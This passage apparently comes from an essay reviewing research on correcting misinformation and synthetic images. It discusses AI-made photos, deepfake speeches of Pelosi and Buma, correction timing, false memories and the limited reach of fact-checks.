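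Fact-checkers often explain who made a fake and why, which is worth knowing but may not make the correction more effective. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, found no evidence that corrections worked better when they explained the error as a deliberate deception or an honest mistake. This fits the updating account. Learning that an X user generated the Maduro picture tells people where it came from, but doesn't fill the gap in their understanding of the capture.

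Many synthetic reenactments don't supply a cause. The scene of the kneeling woman doesn't explain the raid, so removing it leaves no gap in the account of what happened. It purports to show how Venezuelans reacted, and the true replacement would be the street interviews, in which reactions were mixed. The experiments on causes are therefore a better guide to the invented police charge than to this scene.

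### Correcting AI-made images

In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025), the corrections concerned 20 false headlines, each written to match a picture from a Reddit forum for AI images made with Midjourney. The 212 American participants also saw 20 true headlines with real photographs. They first rated how realistic and surprising each picture was and how much evidence it gave for its headline, then rated how much they believed the headline, from 0 to 10.

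People believed false headlines more when they found the picture realistic or thought it gave strong evidence. Each extra point for realism went with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point for strength of evidence with 0.29. Because these are the participants' own ratings, finding a story likely may partly have made its picture seem more convincing.

Participants then read whether each headline was true or false, this time without the pictures. Average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13. After the correction, realism and evidence no longer predicted belief. If this holds more widely, a more convincing fake will mislead more people but won't be harder to correct.

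A week later, participants remembered fairly well which headlines had been false, but their memory was worst for the headlines they had believed most, where they most needed the correction. On a scale where 5 meant no recollection and 10 a confident correct answer, the study's statistical model predicts a score of about 7.5 for a headline someone had believed to an average degree and about 6.5 for one they had fully believed.

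The result is encouraging, with two reservations. First, Guo and colleagues used headlines about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena to avoid prior attitudes, so participants had no partisan reason to resist the corrections. Second, the later questions asked people to apply or recall the "true" and "false" tags they had read, and someone could answer correctly but still picture the scene whenever the subject came up.

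### Fake speeches by Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma

Repairing a politician's reputation is harder than correcting belief in a false headline. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands over about a week in 2021. Participants watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake made the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. The Dutch one showed the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

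Some people read tips on spotting false news before the video, and others read a point-by-point fact-check straight after it. The researchers questioned everyone again two and five days later.

Petrova reports that viewers in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politicians. The fact-check made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations, and the tips had almost no effect on either. Americans who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi, though they found it no more believable.

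The fact-check probably failed because it told viewers that the video was false, which most of them already suspected. Their suspicion hadn't protected Pelosi, so greater certainty was unlikely to. The damage didn't depend on viewers believing the video, and may have come from the unpleasantness of watching her say such things.

Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, without any help from the fact-check. That is good news for a politician who faces one fake, but much less reassuring if a new one appears every few days before an election. The fading may also depend on how odd these speeches were. Evidence is mixed on whether retracted claims continue to affect people's impressions of a person. *Did he or didn’t he?* discusses one possible reason, which is that the effects may last only when the claims fit what people otherwise know about the person. Pelosi's supposed sympathy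 for the rioters doesn't fit anything else about her. The effects of a fake that exaggerated a real weakness could last longer, but this experiment didn't include one.

The study does not show whether anyone later recalled Pelosi as having defended the riot.

### When to correct, and what to include

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested whether corrections work better before, during or after exposure to a headline. In the study, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media. A "true" or "false" tag appeared just before, alongside or just after each headline, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again.

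Tags shown afterwards reduced misjudgements by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside. Tags shown beforehand had little effect, increasing errors by 6.6% in one experiment and reducing them by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues think a later tag works as feedback, because people have just committed to an answer and notice whether they were right. The pattern supports the retrieval account. If the problem were an unwillingness to revise beliefs, tags shown beforehand should have worked best, because people would not yet have formed a belief to revise.

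Much of the overall advantage of showing tags after headlines came from true headlines, which people were more willing to accept a week later if the "true" tag had come afterwards. For false headlines alone, tags shown afterwards were not reliably better than tags shown alongside. The effect on true headlines matters for memory of real events, but platforms seldom tag true stories. These results are therefore weak support for replacing labels on fakes with later corrections.

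The "afterwards" corrections in this experiment also came only seconds later, on the next screen, when people had just judged the headline. The experiment therefore can't show whether a correction works better after an hour than after a month. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer delay might even help, as delayed feedback sometimes does in education.

The content of a correction has a clearer effect. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of correction in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*. One false headline, for instance, named Virginia as the state that receives the most federal money, when the right answer was California. A correction could repeat the Virginia claim and mark it false, give only the California version and mark it true, or show both, one after the other. They tested 351 people again after a week and another 369 after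 a month.

Immediately after correction, marking the claim as false worked as well as showing both the false and true versions, and both methods worked better than giving only the truth. Belief in the false headlines later rose again, but at both later tests it was lowest for those corrected with both versions. After a month, marking a claim as false without stating the truth was no longer more effective than stating only the truth. All three methods still worked better than no correction.

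The change in belief over time depended heavily on whether people remembered the correction. Belief stayed low when they were sure of the correction both on the day it was given and a month later, but returned to about its starting level when they were sure only on the day. The retrieval account predicts this, although participants who doubted a headline for other reasons may also have guessed that it had been corrected.

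Each part of the correction with both versions stayed on the screen for eight seconds, so people spent twice as long on it, and some of its benefit may be due to the extra time. The difference was also modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Still, the result suggests a weakness in the most common fact-check of a synthetic scene, which only establishes that the clip is fake. Its effect may look excellent in a test on the same day but fade faster than that of a correction that also shows what happened.

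In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus tested notices given before, during and after false headlines, and found that political loyalty could further weaken the notices' effect.

### Can a correction undo a false memory?

The studies so far measured belief. A correction might still leave a non-believed memory behind, and a small experiment with doctored video found just that. In Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, 20 people copied simple actions, such as clapping or saluting, while a camera filmed them. Two days later they watched the recording, to which the researchers had added clips suggesting that they had performed two other actions. About four hours after that, they learned which clips were fake. They rated both belief and memory on an eight-point scale:

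| Action | Belief before | Belief after | Memory before | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really performed | 7.15 | 6.48 | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| Shown only in fake clips | 5.93 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| Neither performed nor shown | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.55 |

After the correction, belief in the faked actions fell to the level for actions that nobody had suggested. Memory also fell, but stayed above that level. For 42.5% of the faked actions, people rated their memory higher than their belief. The sample was tiny and saluting is not a political event, but this is one of the few studies to give a correction after a doctored video had created a memory.

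False memories of whole childhood events can fade as well. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues, 2021), interviewers persuaded students that plausible events, such as getting lost or running away, had happened to them. The study had 52 participants, according to Inverse. Over three interviews, false memories reached 27% with mild suggestion and 56% with strong suggestion. Participants were then told that a memory can come from a family story or a photograph, and a new interviewer explained that repeated interviews can create false memories. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, respectively. The corrections weakened true memories less.

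A year later, only 5% of the events still counted as false memories. But by then the students had learned the truth and could have asked their parents, so the low figure can't be credited entirely to the two techniques. Students were also more likely to keep believing in the events than to keep remembering them. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unringing the bell* that after the two techniques, about 60% of those in the strong-suggestion group still accepted that the event had happened.

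An outright debriefing is better at reducing belief. Greene and colleagues told 123 people that a story about them getting lost in a shopping centre was made up. Before the debriefing, 52% believed the story without remembering the event, and 13.8% said they remembered it. Immediately afterwards, these figures were about 7% and 11%, and three days later they were 8% and 6%. Most people who still reported a memory no longer believed the event had happened.

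It is unclear whether any of this applies to public events. An interviewer spent hours with each of Oeberst's students, and nobody will do that for the audience of a viral clip. A student can also check a childhood story with the one or two people who would know, but someone who misremembers a protest can find thousands of strangers who remember it the same way.

The public case looks easier in one respect. The techniques don't require anyone to know what really happened. A friend could ask Ana whether she might have seen the kneeling woman on X rather than on television, and that question has a right answer. But even if she works out where she saw the clip, she still has to learn that it was synthetic.

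The techniques also don't always work. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) told 294 people that they had earlier confirmed a childhood event that they had in fact denied. Half then received training about the sources of memories. In the next session, 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the others reported a false belief or memory. Teaching people about memory seems to help less when the suggestion appears to be their own. Bücken and colleagues describe better results from an educational video for witnesses to a filmed mock crime, but the gain was small. The witnesses gave about 64% correct answers on misleading points instead of 59%.

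The closest evidence on public events comes from the pandemic. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, showed readers of an Irish news site invented stories about COVID-19, then told them which ones were false and gave them the facts. When 1,547 of them returned a week later, the overall rate of false memories had fallen from 12% to about 7%, and they found the invented stories less truthful than before.

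The most political of the four stories linked the designers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy known for misusing Facebook data. Of the 179 people who had first claimed to remember it, 40 still did a week after the debriefing. But 70 of the 594 who had not remembered it now said they did, and didn't name the study as the source. Most of the false memories at the second session were therefore new and appeared after people had read that the story was invented. Some of these people had probably seen the story only in the experiment and forgotten where, which is the same mistake Ana makes, except that they had read a correction in between.

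Here too, false memories persisted more than false beliefs. After a second debriefing, about a quarter of participants remembered the app story but no longer believed it, and 11.5% both remembered and believed it. Greene and Murphy didn't include a group without a debriefing because they didn't want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic, so part of the improvement may be ordinary forgetting.

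### How many viewers a correction reaches

These results give good reason for optimism. People told plainly that a story is false mostly stop believing it, and in the Irish deepfake study at least 86% could still identify the fake scandal a week after the debriefing. Slate's readers did worse, but they had to guess which event was invented. The harm to Pelosi and Buma mostly passed within days.

But a debriefing is about the best correction anyone will get. Every participant receives it within minutes, from the people who made the fake, and while paying attention. Outside the laboratory, professional fact-checkers flag only a small fraction of false content, as Brashier and colleagues note. The fact-checks also don't automatically reach the people who saw that content.

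X's Community Notes puts corrections on the post itself. Volunteers write the notes, and X shows one to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which takes time. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a post received about 14% fewer views after a note was attached, but only about 6% fewer over its whole life, because much of the audience had already seen it. They estimated a larger drop in reposts, of nearly half after the note appeared and about an eighth overall.

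Many notes never appear. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued the year before, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. On 74% of the posts, X was not showing the note to all users. The group chose the posts, so the figure may not hold for X as a whole.

In the worked estimate for one fake clip, a correction's reach matters more than its wording. After an ordinary correction with 30% reach, 316,000 people still misremember the event. A perfect correction with the same reach would lower that number only to 280,000, whereas raising the ordinary correction's reach to 90% would more than halve it.

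Present evidence suggests that corrections often fail to reach people who have seen a synthetic reenactment, but usually work when they do. The main exception is attitudes, since people who disbelieved a reenactment could still think less of the politician it showed.

The best-supported correction names the specific false scene and gives the true account next to it. In the film experiments, specific notices worked better than general ones, and in Wahlheim's experiments, showing both versions had the longest-lasting effect. Corrections should also be prompt, because a late one misses most of the audience and arrives after people have begun retelling the story. However, no experiment here shows that an early correction is remembered better.

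Where a genuine image exists, it seems sensible to show it beside the fake, with the fake clearly marked in case someone crops the pair. The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would be easy to correct this way because the original was already public. This suggestion extends the findings on text, since none of these studies tested an image as the replacement. An event that never happened has no original image, but there may be a genuine image of the same place or people. For example, the Hugo Chávez Foundation filmed the undamaged mausoleum, which gave people who had imagined a ruin a real picture of the building.
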